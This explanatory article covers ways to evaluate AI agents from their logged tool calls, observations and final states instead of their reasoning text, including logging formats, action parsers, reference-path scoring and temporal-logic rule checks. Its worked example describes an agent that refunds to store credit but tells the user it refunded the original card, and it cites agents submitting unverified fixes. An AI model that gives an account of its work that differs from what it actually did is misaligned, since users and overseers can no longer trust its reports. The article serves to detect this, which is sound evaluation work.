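# Measuring AI agent behaviour from recorded actions rather than reasoning text

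## What an agent's trace contains and what can be measured in it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. In each round, the model reads some text and then either gives an answer or requests a tool, such as a web search, a file edit or a database update. Software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model reads before producing its next step. Companies use agents to fix software bugs, answer customer-support requests and do research, and a single run can last for hours.

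Evaluators usually grade an agent by whether it finished the task. But a run also leaves a record of the tools the agent called, the inputs it passed to them and the results they returned. A growing body of research uses these records to measure how agents work as well as how often they succeed. Many models also write about their thinking as they go. This text is a separate kind of evidence about the run, and it does not always match the recorded actions.

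### The loop and the software around it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The software runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user and requests no more tools.

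When Codex reads a file, one entry in the raw log holds the tool call, which consists of the tool's name (`shell`), its arguments (the command and the folder to run it in) and an identifier. Another entry with the same identifier holds the output. An output like this is called an observation, which is whatever the tool or environment returns after a call.

Observations differ from state, which is the condition of the files, database or other environment that the agent's calls can change. A call that looks up an order returns information without changing the state, while a call that cancels the order changes it. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, defines the next state as the result of executing a validated action in the current state. In this scheme, the model proposes an action and the software checks it before running it, so a count of logged calls can include some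 that never took effect.

An iteration is one round of the loop, consisting of one model response and any tool calls it contains. The more common word is "turn", but companies use it differently. Bolin uses it for everything from the user's message to the agent's closing reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. In the documentation for its agent toolkit, the AI company Anthropic uses it for a single iteration. In the documentation's example, a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally reports success. This takes four iterations and five tool calls, since the second and third iterations contain two calls each. A limit of two iterations would have stopped the agent before the edit. The run would then be censored, meaning that a limit or a technical failure ended it before the agent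 finished, so nobody knows how it would have continued.

The harness, or scaffold, is the software that offers the tools, runs the calls and sets the limits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, so any measurement of an agent's behaviour reflects both the model and the harness. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) use the "agent stack" as their unit, which consists of the model, the harness, the reasoning-effort setting and the sampling settings. They treat the same model in a new harness as a new stack.

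### The trace as a sequence of triples

The full record of one run is its trace; papers often call it a trajectory. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, parse a trace into one triple per iteration, made up of an observation, a thought and an action. With *o* for the observation, *r* for the reasoning text and *a* for the action, a run of *n* iterations is

τ = (o₁, r₁, a₁), (o₂, r₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, rₙ, aₙ)

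Here o₁ is the user's request and anything else the agent receives at the start. Each action aₜ except the last is one or more tool calls, and their results become the next observation, oₜ₊₁. The last action, aₙ, is the final message. The sequence does not include the state, so an evaluator who wants to know it has to inspect the environment separately or infer it from the observations.

In the fictional run below, a customer-service agent has the task "cancel order 118 if it has not shipped and refund the original card". The agent makes one call in each of the first seven iterations and gives its final answer in the eighth. The table shows each observation beside the call that produced it and includes reasoning text only where it concerns the refund.

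| Iteration | Reasoning text before the action | Action | Observation returned | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not shown | `search_orders(name)` | Error | Unchanged |
| 2 | not shown | `search_orders(name)` | Same error | Unchanged |
| 3 | not shown | `search_orders(email)` | Success: finds order 118 | Unchanged |
| 4 | not shown | `get_order(118)` | Not shipped | Unchanged |
| 5 | not shown | `get_order(118)` | Not shipped | Unchanged |
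| 6 | not shown | `cancel_order(118)` | Success | Order 118 cancelled |
| 7 | The refund goes to the original card | `refund(118, store credit)` | Success | Refund issued as store credit |
| 8 | not shown | Final answer: the refund goes to the original card | None | Unchanged |

### What remains without the reasoning text

Suppose an evaluator deletes every *r* from the trace. The remainder is

τ′ = (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, aₙ)

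A structured measurement is any quantity the evaluator can compute from τ′ and any state snapshots the harness took. Two runs with the same observations, actions and states therefore get the same value, whatever the model wrote in between. In the notation of *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a system for checking whether agents follow procedures, the model produces a thought at every step, but the recorded step contains only the tool's name, its arguments, the result and the step's position in the sequence.

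Deleting the reasoning text changes only the record. The model still had that text in its context when it produced each action, and an agent that could not write such text might well have acted differently.

Without the reasoning text, an evaluator can still count tool calls and errors, find repeated calls, check the order of steps, and test whether an argument matches something that an earlier call returned. Some measurements, but not all, compare the calls with a reference path, which is a list of calls that a correct run is expected to contain. Elkoussy and Perez also check that every file path, identifier and number in the final answer appears somewhere in the tool outputs.

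Harnesses do not always keep reasoning text in a separate field. In *CB-Agent* (2026), an agent can take a "Think" action that contains only reasoning. The environment always returns "OK" and does not change, but the action still counts as a step in the run. Codex has a planning tool whose arguments include a free-text explanation. An evaluator who deletes only the official reasoning field would leave this text in the data. A workable rule is to treat as reasoning text any call, or part of a call, that contains only the model's commentary and can neither fetch information nor change the environment. Evaluators can choose whether to count such calls as steps, but they have to make the same choice for every agent in a comparison.

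The final message stays in τ′ because the user receives it. In the order-118 run, an evaluator can therefore compare the message's sentence about the card with the argument passed to `refund` without reading the reasoning text.

Measurements that don't depend on reasoning text are also useful because many commercial models do not return their full reasoning. Anthropic tells developers that the text in a "thinking" block is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and that many of its models leave the block empty by default. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says that reasoning tokens are not visible through its API. In the Codex log that Bolin prints, the reasoning entry is a short summary next to an encrypted block. The *r* in a trace may therefore be the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, or blank, so differences between two agents' reasoning text can reflect what each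 company chooses to display rather than how the agents reason.

Measuring only actions loses whatever the model put only into words. Badertdinov and Golubev, who do not inspect reasoning, acknowledge that verbal planning may carry information about intent that tool calls lack. The work of Gao and colleagues gives an idea of how much is lost. They label passages in both the thoughts and the actions, and find planning, evaluating and reflecting in the traces of SWE-agent, a coding agent. An earlier analysis of the same agent's commands had sorted them into reproducing a bug, locating it, editing and submitting. An evaluator can recognise an edit from the call alone, but planning is harder to recognise that way unless the agent writes its plan to a file or a tool.

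### Outcome, behaviour and account

Three things in a run are open to measurement, and evaluations often run them together.

The *outcome* is whether the agent solved the task, regardless of how. For tasks that involve changing something, the evidence is the final state. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For tasks that involve answering a question, the outcome is whether the answer is right. In both cases someone has to define success, and the definition can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

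An agent's *behaviour* is its actions, in order, with the observations that came before and after them. Gao and colleagues define runtime behaviour as the observable actions an agent takes during execution.

The *account* is what the model writes about its behaviour, both before the action, in the reasoning text, and afterwards, in the final message. In the order-118 run, the account consists of the two statements about the original card. The behaviour is in the column of actions, and the evidence for the outcome is in the last column. An evaluator who read only the final message would not know about the failed searches or the argument passed to `refund`. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, records user queries, tool calls, results and replies as a single sequence because the reply alone obscures what the agent did in its environment.

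### How one outcome can hide different behaviours

An outcome is a single value, often just pass or fail, and many sequences of actions can lead to the same one. Elkoussy and Perez show this with two runs of an agent that answers questions about a code repository. In one run, the agent searches the repository, reads a file and bases its answer on what it found. In the other, it gives the same answer from what the model learned in training, without retrieving anything. Both answers are correct, but the second stays correct only while the repository matches what the model learned. In some work, skipping the step is itself an error, as in their example of a clinical agent that omits a required check for contraindications and happens to make the right recommendation.

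In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 successful runs by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues where a fix passes if the project's tests pass. They classed 122 of the runs (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent reached a working fix but along the way broke things it had already fixed, retried blindly, skipped verification, or explored, edited and tested in a disordered sequence. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. These figures depend on the cutoff score between lucky and solid runs, which Sahoo and colleagues used pilot data to set at about the score that best separated passing runs from failing ones. The spread between models is harder to attribute to the cutoff, because the same one applied to all of them. On a much larger set of runs, Badertdinov and Golubev likewise found that agents with nearly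 equal solve rates can work quite differently.

A correct answer can also hide a fault that the agent worked around. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic word problems and a calculator, and corrupted each calculator result with a probability of 15%. They separately recorded what the calculator should have returned, what it did return, which value the model used next, and the final answer. In one run the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The model used 6 instead, without rerunning the calculation or mentioning the discrepancy, and its final answer was correct. If we checked only the outcome, we would count that run as an ordinary success, and if we searched for repeated calculator calls, we would find no sign of checking, although something in the model's processing had evidently replaced the wrong number.

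That run also shows a limit of structured measurement. The 6 appeared in the model's next thought. An evaluator can still find a corrected value in τ′ if it appears in a later tool call or in the final answer, but if it appears only in the reasoning text, deleting that text removes the evidence of the correction.

### Detectors, judges and two statistics

Evaluators use detectors to turn traces into numbers. A detector is a rule or a model that assigns a trace a behaviour label, such as "verified" or "looped". The search for repeated calculator calls is a very simple detector.

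An LLM judge is a language model used to grade a run or an answer. Elkoussy and Perez gave a judge the question, the tool trace and the answer, asked whether the trace supported every factual claim, and averaged five independent verdicts. A judge's grade counts as a structured measurement if the judge receives only τ′, even though its verdicts can vary from one reading to the next.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would give, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The correction matters when one label is very common. If two people each mark 90% of runs as "verified" and agree on 90 runs out of 100, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Two members of Gao's team independently labelled 20 sentences describing agent behaviour and reached a kappa of 0.87 on ten broad categories and 0.72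 on finer ones, though the sample was small.

AUROC is the chance that a predictor of failure scores a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For a quality score, where low values indicate failure, AUROC is the chance that the failed run scores lower. The quality score of Sahoo and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.755 on their pilot runs, so the failed run scored lower in about three out of four pairs. They had tuned the score's weights on those same runs to maximize AUROC, so 0.755 probably overstates how well the score predicts failure.

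## Recording runs and turning raw logs into comparable actions

A detector can use only what the harness saved. If the log of the order-118 run held nothing but tool names, it would show three searches, two look-ups, a cancellation and a refund, but it would not show that two of the searches failed or that the refund went to store credit. Even complete logs are hard to compare, because each harness has its own tools and format. Evaluators therefore translate the raw calls into a shared set of actions before counting anything.

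### The fields of a usable record

| Field | What an evaluator loses without it |
|---|---|
| Call identifier | The link between a call and its result when one iteration contains several calls |
| Arguments as the model wrote them | Malformed or rejected requests, and any difference between what the model asked for and what ran |
| Arguments as the harness ran them | What the tool really received |
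| Full result | Whether a later argument or claim came from something the agent had seen |
| Error | The difference between retrying a failed call and repeating a successful one |
| State before and after | Changes that the tool did not report, and proof of those it did |
| Start time and duration | The difference between working and waiting, and the order of calls that ran in parallel |
| Stop reason | Whether the agent finished or a limit cut the run short |
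| Harness and model version | Whether new behaviour could come from new software |

The two versions of the arguments differ when a harness rejects a call or changes it, for example by adding a default setting. Badertdinov and Golubev count malformed and rejected calls among an agent's attempts, but leave them out when calculating what share of its actions went to reading, editing or testing. Logging only executed calls would undercount the attempts, and logging only requests would distort the shares.

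Recording state takes extra work because a tool's result may not show everything the call changed. Snapshots before and after every call show which call made each change. Snapshots only at the start and end of the run take less storage, but the evaluator then has to infer which call was responsible.

Timing and stop reasons matter because they can help explain why one agent's trace is longer than another's. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 51 tasks that involved getting the software behind a piece of published research running on an empty cloud machine. All five used the same harness, OpenHands, whose shell tool sometimes stops waiting before a slow command has finished. An agent can control the wait through an optional argument, which GPT-5.3-Codex set on every shell call and Gemini-3.1-Pro on only 2% of them. Gemini's runs therefore contained many more of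 these timeouts, which made its traces longer without adding any deployment work.

The same benchmark produced 181 failed runs. The agent decided to stop in 102 of them, and the rest hit a time or step limit. Agents that stopped had either misjudged their work or given up. The runs that hit a limit are censored, meaning the log doesn't show how they would have ended. The proportions varied by model, with GPT-5.4-Mini ending 42 of its 47 failed runs itself and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 5 of 27. Without a recorded stop reason, an evaluator would treat all of these runs as the same kind of failure.

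Full logs are risky to keep because arguments and results can contain personal data, passwords and company secrets. A monitoring guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) advises companies to redact such content before it leaves their own systems, and to keep raw content only for sampled runs, failures and debugging. Its sample record of a search keeps the tool's name, the duration, the status and a summary of the result ("10 issues returned, 3 open"), but redacts the arguments. Without them, a reader can't tell from the record whether the agent's next search repeated this one.

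One way round the problem is to run the detectors inside the company's systems and export only their labels. Another is to replace each argument with a hash, a short code computed from the text, as the guide suggests for retrieval queries. Identical arguments have identical hashes, so they can still be matched, but the hashes don't reveal what the agent was looking for.

### Traces as nested spans

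Monitoring software usually stores a trace as a tree of spans. A span is the record of one operation, with a name, a start time, a duration, a status, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent. For an agent, the whole run is the root of the tree, and the model calls and tool calls sit beneath it. The order-118 run would begin like this:

```
invoke_agent order_assistant
    chat example-model
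    execute_tool search_orders    error
    chat example-model
    execute_tool search_orders    error
    chat example-model
    execute_tool search_orders    ok
```

These names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* uses the operation name `invoke_agent` for running an agent and `execute_tool` for running a tool. A model call gets its own span, which the project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names after the operation and the model, as in `chat gpt-4`.

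Attributes on the spans hold most of the fields in the table. `gen_ai.tool.call.id` identifies a call, and OpenTelemetry defines `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` as the parameters passed to it. The model's request can appear again in the chat history. In an example from OpenTelemetry, a request for the weather in Paris and the reply "rainy, 57°F" carry the same identifier, as requests and replies do in the Codex log. But the chat history is optional, and a harness on default settings leaves it out.

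`gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` records why the model stopped generating one response, such as reaching a token limit. If a step limit ends the run, every response in it may still have an ordinary finish reason, so evaluators need a separate status for the whole run. AAIF proposes the values completed, failed, cancelled, timed out, partial and blocked. The conventions also record the model that the harness requested separately from the model that answered. The example values are `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`, and only the second identifies a particular version. None of these attributes records the state of the environment, so the harness has to provide snapshots of it.

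The tree structure matters most when an agent hands work to other agents, because counting only the calls directly beneath the root would make the delegating agent look almost idle. AAIF recommends giving each sub-agent its own trace, linked to the parent. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, fixes the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers, so a tool's server can add its own spans to the same tree. These spans can show what the server did with a request.

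OpenTelemetry still marks its generative AI conventions as "Development", with a few exceptions such as `error.type`, which is stable. Its *Moved* notice directs readers to a separate repository for the conventions. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release in the new repository as of 21 August.

Some field names in OpenTelemetry's conventions have changed between versions. In version 1.37, `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`, according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software uses version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default. Two harnesses can therefore both follow the conventions but use different names for the same field, which is a good reason to store the version of the conventions with each run.

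### A rule-based parser for coding agents

Standard field names do not make actions comparable. An `execute_tool` span may contain a call to a file editor in one harness and a shell command that rewrites the same file in another. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the harness's editing tool in one harness and 92.4% in another. Counting calls by tool name would therefore have reflected the harness more than the model's behaviour.

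Their answer is a parser, a program that applies fixed text patterns to each call and its output. They ran it on 143,209 traces from 125 agent configurations. It gives each call four main labels:

- **Primary operation** has ten values: exploring the repository, searching it, reading a file, changing a file, running the project's tests, inspecting the changes so far, installing or building packages, another operation, no repository operation, and unknown.
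- **Target file role** separates test files from other files. The parser decides from the path, so a folder called `tests/` or a name beginning with `test_` marks a test file. Some calls touch both kinds, and some paths remain unresolved.
- **Mutation type** records whether the call created, edited or deleted files, or did a mixture of these.
- **Read mode** separates opening a file from scrolling further through one that is already open. An additional label records whether the agent read the whole file or a range of lines.

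For example, the command `sed -n '40,80p' src/refund.py` prints lines 40 to 80 of a file. Under these rules, it is a direct read of a non-test file, limited to a range of lines, with no mutation. A call that opens the same lines in a built-in file viewer looks quite different but should get the same labels.

To check the parser, Badertdinov and Golubev compared its labels with those of six language models from different companies. After fixing the parser's rules, they drew 500 calls from runs they had not used to develop those rules. They spread the sample over 17 categories so that it would contain enough rare operations. They did not give the models the parser's labels or the outcomes of the runs. A label became the reference only if at least five of the six models assigned it.

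| Field | Calls with a reference label | Parser's agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Primary operation | 94.0% | 82.4% |
| Target file role | 96.6% | 77.0% |
| Mutation type | 98.2% | 68.8% |
| Read mode | 99.0% | 96.6% |

The sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous calls, so 82.4% is not an estimate of the parser's accuracy on an ordinary run, where easy cases are probably more common. The percentages also cannot all be calculated from the same set of cases. All four labels matched the reference in 77.5% of cases, so mutation type, one of the four, must have matched in at least that many. The 68.8% reported for mutation type may cover only calls that change files.

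Mutation type is hard for a rule to identify because the same command text can have different effects. The command `cat > notes.txt` creates a file if none exists and overwrites it if one does. A snapshot of the files before the call would show which happened. Badertdinov and Golubev treat any measurement that depends heavily on file paths or mutation types as a rough proxy. Their audit covered only single calls, so it does not validate measurements built from sequences of calls.

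### Joining each action to the environment's response

The four labels describe what a call was meant to do, and the parser stores success or failure separately. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, put both into one symbol. They too use fixed text patterns, and they applied them to 9,374 traces from 19 coding agents. Their encoding has 13 symbols in five groups:

- Three symbols cover locating code, by browsing a whole file, reading a targeted part or searching.
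- Four cover edits: `P` for a clean edit, `Ps` for one followed by a syntax error, `Pi` for one followed by an import error, and `Pr` for another edit to a file the agent had already edited.
- Four cover validation: `Vp` for a test run that passed, `Vf` for a test failure, `Ve` for a runtime error, and `Vr` for a script that reproduces the bug.
- `E` covers setting up the environment.
- `G` covers everything else, including submitting the work.

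Earlier schemes encoded only the agent's actions, not the environment's responses. One sorted actions into eight types and another into four, and both recorded passing and failing tests the same way. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two agents that attempted the same one-line fix in the same harness, in 37 and 36 actions. One made a single edit and solved the task, while the other made many edits, produced 28 syntax errors and failed. An encoding without responses would show that the second agent edited a lot, but not that its edits kept breaking the file.

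The joint symbols are compact and easy to read in sequence, but they depend on how the harness reports errors. An edit counts as clean if the observation contains no error, so the same syntax mistake would produce `Ps` in a harness that checks syntax after every edit and `P` in one that doesn't. The symbols can also depend on file names. The pattern for `Vr` matches files called `reproduce_*.py` or something similar, so an agent that gives its script an unusual name may get a different symbol for the same work.

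### Labels that a language model assigns

Gao and colleagues built Act-ONOMY, a taxonomy meant for agents of every kind, from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. Its three levels contain 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 narrow categories. The ten actions are grounding (exchanging information with users, tools and surroundings), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory.

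A language model picks out the passages that indicate a behaviour, labels each one at all three levels, and includes the quotation that supports the label. For difficult passages, it can consult a library of ambiguous cases that people have already decided. If no existing sub-action or narrow category fits, the model can propose a new one.

In one failed run, a coding agent wrote that testing its change would be sensible, noted that it could not run the necessary server, and submitted anyway. Act-ONOMY gave this iteration separate labels for planning a check, recognising a limit and ending the run. The 13-symbol encoding would record only `G`, because the iteration's only action was to submit. A rule could still detect that the agent submitted edited code without a passing test, but the agent's stated reason appears only in the reasoning text.

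Act-ONOMY's more detailed labels draw partly on the reasoning text, so an agent whose provider hides or summarises that text would seem to plan and reflect less. A model that labelled only τ′ would avoid this problem.

### Choosing between rules and model labelling

The best argument for rules is that the same trace always gets the same labels. Anyone can inspect the pattern behind a label, and running the patterns over another hundred thousand traces takes very little compute. If the rules use only calls and observations, an agent's description of its own work cannot affect the labels. When a rule is wrong, an evaluator can correct it and relabel every run.

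Rules also make consistent errors, which can bias a comparison. If a parser often fails to find the file path inside an inline Python script, it will undercount edits by agents that use such scripts more often, and more data will not average this out. Rules are also specific to a domain. Badertdinov and Golubev's ten operations cover work on code repositories and have no category for cancelling an order, so analysing a customer-service agent would require a new set.

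Model labelling works better for unfamiliar tools, unusual commands and passages whose meaning depends on context, but it costs more and the labels can change with the model. Gao and colleagues had three models label the same 523 passages and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. Agreement was 0.76 for the ten actions and 0.65 for the narrowest categories. These figures cover only passages that all three models had picked out, so they leave out disagreements over which passages show a behaviour at all. Two people who labelled 90 passages reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 on the ten actions but only 0.27 on the narrowest categories, whose definitions may be too fine for any labeller to apply consistently.

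The evidence favours using rules to count reads, edits and test runs, with a model or a person checking a sample. Model labelling makes more sense for calls that the rules mark as unknown and for behaviour that no fixed pattern captures. In either case, evaluators should keep the raw trace, because they need the original call to correct a label later.

### What counts as one action

Even with perfect labels, a count of actions depends on whether the unit is a command or a sub-command. A shell command can chain several operations. For example, `cd project && pip install -r requirements.txt && make` enters a folder, installs packages and builds the software, so it is one command with three sub-commands. Wang and colleagues counted both, splitting each command wherever `&&`, `||` or `;` joins two parts at the top level. The table gives their averages per task, with the last column calculated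 from the two before it.

| Model | Steps | Commands | Sub-commands | Sub-commands per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44.5 | 37.2 | 178.7 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7 | 53.3 | 143.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.8 | 55.3 | 84.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 21.7 | 19.9 | 75.3 | 3.8 |
| Grok-4.20 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 115.3 | 11.1 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro issued the most commands of any model, more than five times as many as Grok-4.20, which issued the fewest. But Grok ran more sub-commands than Gemini because it packed about eleven into each command. An evaluator who counted only commands might wrongly call Grok hasty or economical.

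A similar reversal appears in data analysis. In *TraceBench*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026) gave agents measurements from simulated mechanical systems and asked which physical property, if any, had changed. In one condition, Gemini-3.1-Pro ran Python 39 times per task on average and Claude Opus 4.6 ran it 23 times, but Claude wrote about 2,100 Python statements to Gemini's 1,300. Each model ran in its own company's harness, so the harnesses may account for part of the difference.

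Splitting commands into sub-commands does not always give a more accurate record of what the agent did. A sub-command the agent wrote may never have run, because the shell runs the part after `&&` only if the previous part succeeded, and the part after `||` only if it failed. With `;`, the shell runs both parts but normally reports only the exit status of the last, so the error field can miss an earlier error. A loop that processes a hundred files still counts as one sub-command.

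The right unit depends on the question. Iterations measure how often the harness queried the model, sub-commands approximate how much work the agent asked for, and commands measure how often the agent got feedback. An agent that chains eleven operations in one command sees the results only after the whole chain ends, so it has fewer chances to change course than one that runs them separately.

The unit also affects each activity's share of the actions. If an agent edits a file and runs the tests in one command, a parser that allows one label per call has to drop either the edit or the test. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore also store an ordered list of the operations inside each call. These lists matched the reference in 86.0% of cases. They are also used to count test runs, so one call can include several test runs.

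## Scoring calls, final state and reported results against a specification

Once an evaluator has a comparable list of actions, they need a specification to judge whether those actions were right. A specification describes what a correct run does or leaves behind. It can list the expected calls, set rules about their order, describe the final state, or give the values that the answer should report. These forms catch different faults, so the order-118 run passes some checks and fails others.

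### Matching calls to a reference path

The simplest specification is a reference path. For the order-118 task, it could contain three calls:

```
get_order(118)
cancel_order(118)
refund(118, original card)
```

ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, defines three ways to compare such a list with the calls an agent made:

- **Exact match** requires the same calls in the same order, with none missing and none added.
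- **In-order match** requires every reference call in the reference order, but allows other calls in between.
- **Any-order match** requires every reference call in any order, and also allows other calls.

Each comparison gives 1 or 0. ADK recommends exact match where a small deviation could change the result, and any-order match for cases such as an agent running five searches whose order doesn't matter. Exact match, the strictest test, is the default. Names vary between products. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, calls its modes `strict` and `unordered`, and its strict mode compares messages as well as tool calls.

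Precision and recall give partial credit. Suppose the reference has *m* calls and the agent made *n*. Pair up matching calls, using each call at most once, and let *M* be the largest possible number of pairs. Then

recall = *M* / *m*  and  precision = *M* / *n*

Recall is the share of the reference's expected calls that the agent made, and precision is the share of the agent's calls that were expected. The order-118 run contains seven calls.

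| Score | Comparing names only | Comparing names and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 1 | 0 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 0 |
| Recall | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Precision | 3/7 | 2/7 |

The agent called every tool in the reference, so the error appears only in the arguments, which sent the refund to store credit. The sample data in Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* include a similar case, in which the reference call turns off `device_2` but the agent turns off `device_3`. A score based only on tool names would be perfect, even though the agent turned off the wrong device.

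The rule that each call can be used only once also affects precision. Google Cloud defines precision as the share of the agent's calls that appear anywhere in the reference, so both look-ups of order 118 would count. Precision would then be 4/7 by name and 3/7 with arguments, and the agent could raise it further by repeating the look-up.

An identifier or amount in a tool call's arguments has to match exactly, but two search queries can differ in wording and return the same results. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) therefore gives each tool's parameters their own matching conditions, which determine which values are acceptable.

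A call that lowers precision can still be useful. The reference for order 118 contains no search, because the user supplied the order number. But the agent's third search found the order from the customer's email address, which is some evidence that the order belongs to that customer. This search counts against precision just as the two failed searches before it do.

### When several paths are valid

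The usual objection to reference paths is that most tasks have more than one good solution, so a mismatch may show only that the agent chose a different one. *GuardianAgentBench* partly addresses this by replacing the fixed list with a graph that records which calls must finish before each expected call. Calls that don't depend on each other can come in any order, but a different choice of tools still counts as a mismatch.

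*GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 349 tasks in geographic information systems, the software analysts use to work with maps and spatial data. The tasks came from questions practitioners asked on a public forum, and the reference paths averaged 11.7 calls. Every agent had the same 128 tools. A run succeeded only if its output file matched a stored correct file within a small tolerance.

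To compare paths fairly, Pothuri and colleagues first mapped each tool to the operation it performs, so two tools that did the same job counted as one operation. They ignored calls that only inspected data and calls that returned an error. The score was the share of the reference's distinct operations that the agent performed, with equivalent substitutes allowed and no deduction for extra work. If any model solved a task without performing a required operation, they removed that operation from the requirements. This affected 156 of the 349 tasks. Eight tasks lost all their requirements, and they left those unscored.

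On this lenient measure, the agents performed 68–83% of the required operations, but they solved only 12–33% of the tasks. The gap arises because a single missing operation can fail a whole task. An agent that leaves out one operation in twelve still scores 92% on operations, even though the omission may ruin the file.

The two measures correlated at about 0.98 across the six models but at only 0.42 across individual runs. The share of operations performed therefore ranked these models well but was a weak guide to whether a particular run had worked.

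The score ignores arguments and order, and order matters in some tasks but not in others. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to place a point inside each neighbourhood on a map of San Francisco. It computed the points before converting the map to the required coordinate system, while the reference converted first. Every call ran without error, but the points were wrong. In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 read values from an aerial image and then computed a vegetation index from them. The reference did these steps in the opposite order, but the answer was still correct. A strict rule about order would have failed both runs, and a score that ignores order doesn't distinguish the incorrect run from the correct one.

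Pothuri and colleagues also labelled the causes of 1,381 failed runs, allowing more than one label per run. A required operation was missing in 28.3% of them, and operations came in the wrong order in 18.4%. In 14.1%, the agent performed every required operation in a valid order but still produced a wrong file. Making the comparison more tolerant of alternative paths cannot reveal these failures. For tasks that leave a checkable product, it is sensible to judge success on the product and use the path to help explain failures, as Pothuri and colleagues do.

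### Rules over sequences

Some requirements hold whichever path the agent takes. "Look up before writing" is an example: the agent should read a record before changing it. AgentLTL, the system that Elkoussy and Perez built for checking procedures, expresses such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. In this notation, G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step". Their example

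G(search → F cite)

requires the agent to follow every search with a citation at some point.

"Look up before writing" needs an operator that looks in the other direction. In standard temporal logic, *p* W *q* means that *p* holds until *q* happens, or forever if *q* never does. With ¬ for "not", the rule for cancellations is

for every order *x*: ¬cancel_order(*x*) W get_order(*x*)

In words, the agent must not cancel an order until it has looked that order up. The order-118 run satisfies this rule because the agent first looked up the order in iteration 4 and cancelled it in iteration 6. The rule allows any number of searches and repeated look-ups, so many paths satisfy it.

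The rule needs the variable *x* because without it an agent could look up order 117, cancel order 118 and pass. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) explicitly requires the earlier look-up to concern the entity and the state that the agent then acts on. An agent can also obey the rule but act on outdated information, for example if order 118 ships between the look-up and the cancellation.

To combine several rules into one score, Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and compute

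compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Suppose the order-118 specification has three rules: look up before cancelling (weight 2), cancel before refunding (weight 1), and refund the original card (weight 1). The run breaks only the last rule, so its compliance is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If that rule had weight 6, the same run would score 0.33. A compliance score therefore means little unless the evaluator also publishes the weights.

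In their own benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez put about 73% of the weight on the order and number of calls. They gave less weight to arguments the agent had to calculate, because one early arithmetic mistake would otherwise make every later check fail. Seven models each attempted 360 runs of synthetic procedures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of its runs, but its compliance averaged 0.735. Qwen3-Next-80B had higher compliance, at 0.874, and was right in 43.3% of runs.

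Most violations concerned the order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfied only 15.3% of the checks on the overall sequence. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models often run calls in parallel that the procedure requires one after another. Whether this is a fault depends on why the procedure requires that order. An agent must check a patient's allergies before prescribing, but it can run two independent look-ups at the same time without harm.

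A harness can enforce some of these rules during the run, for example by blocking a cancellation if the agent has not done a look-up first. It cannot do this for a rule such as "every search must lead to a citation", because the citation might still come. If a run is censored after a search but before any citation, the rule is undecided, and an evaluator should not count it as broken.

AgentLTL can also express rules about the answer. One rule counts an answer as "grounded" if every identifier, file path and number in the final message appears in some tool output. Elkoussy and Perez compared this rule with an LLM judge that read the tool trace, using 1,917 runs in which agents answered questions about Python repositories. The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of the runs, but their agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.09.

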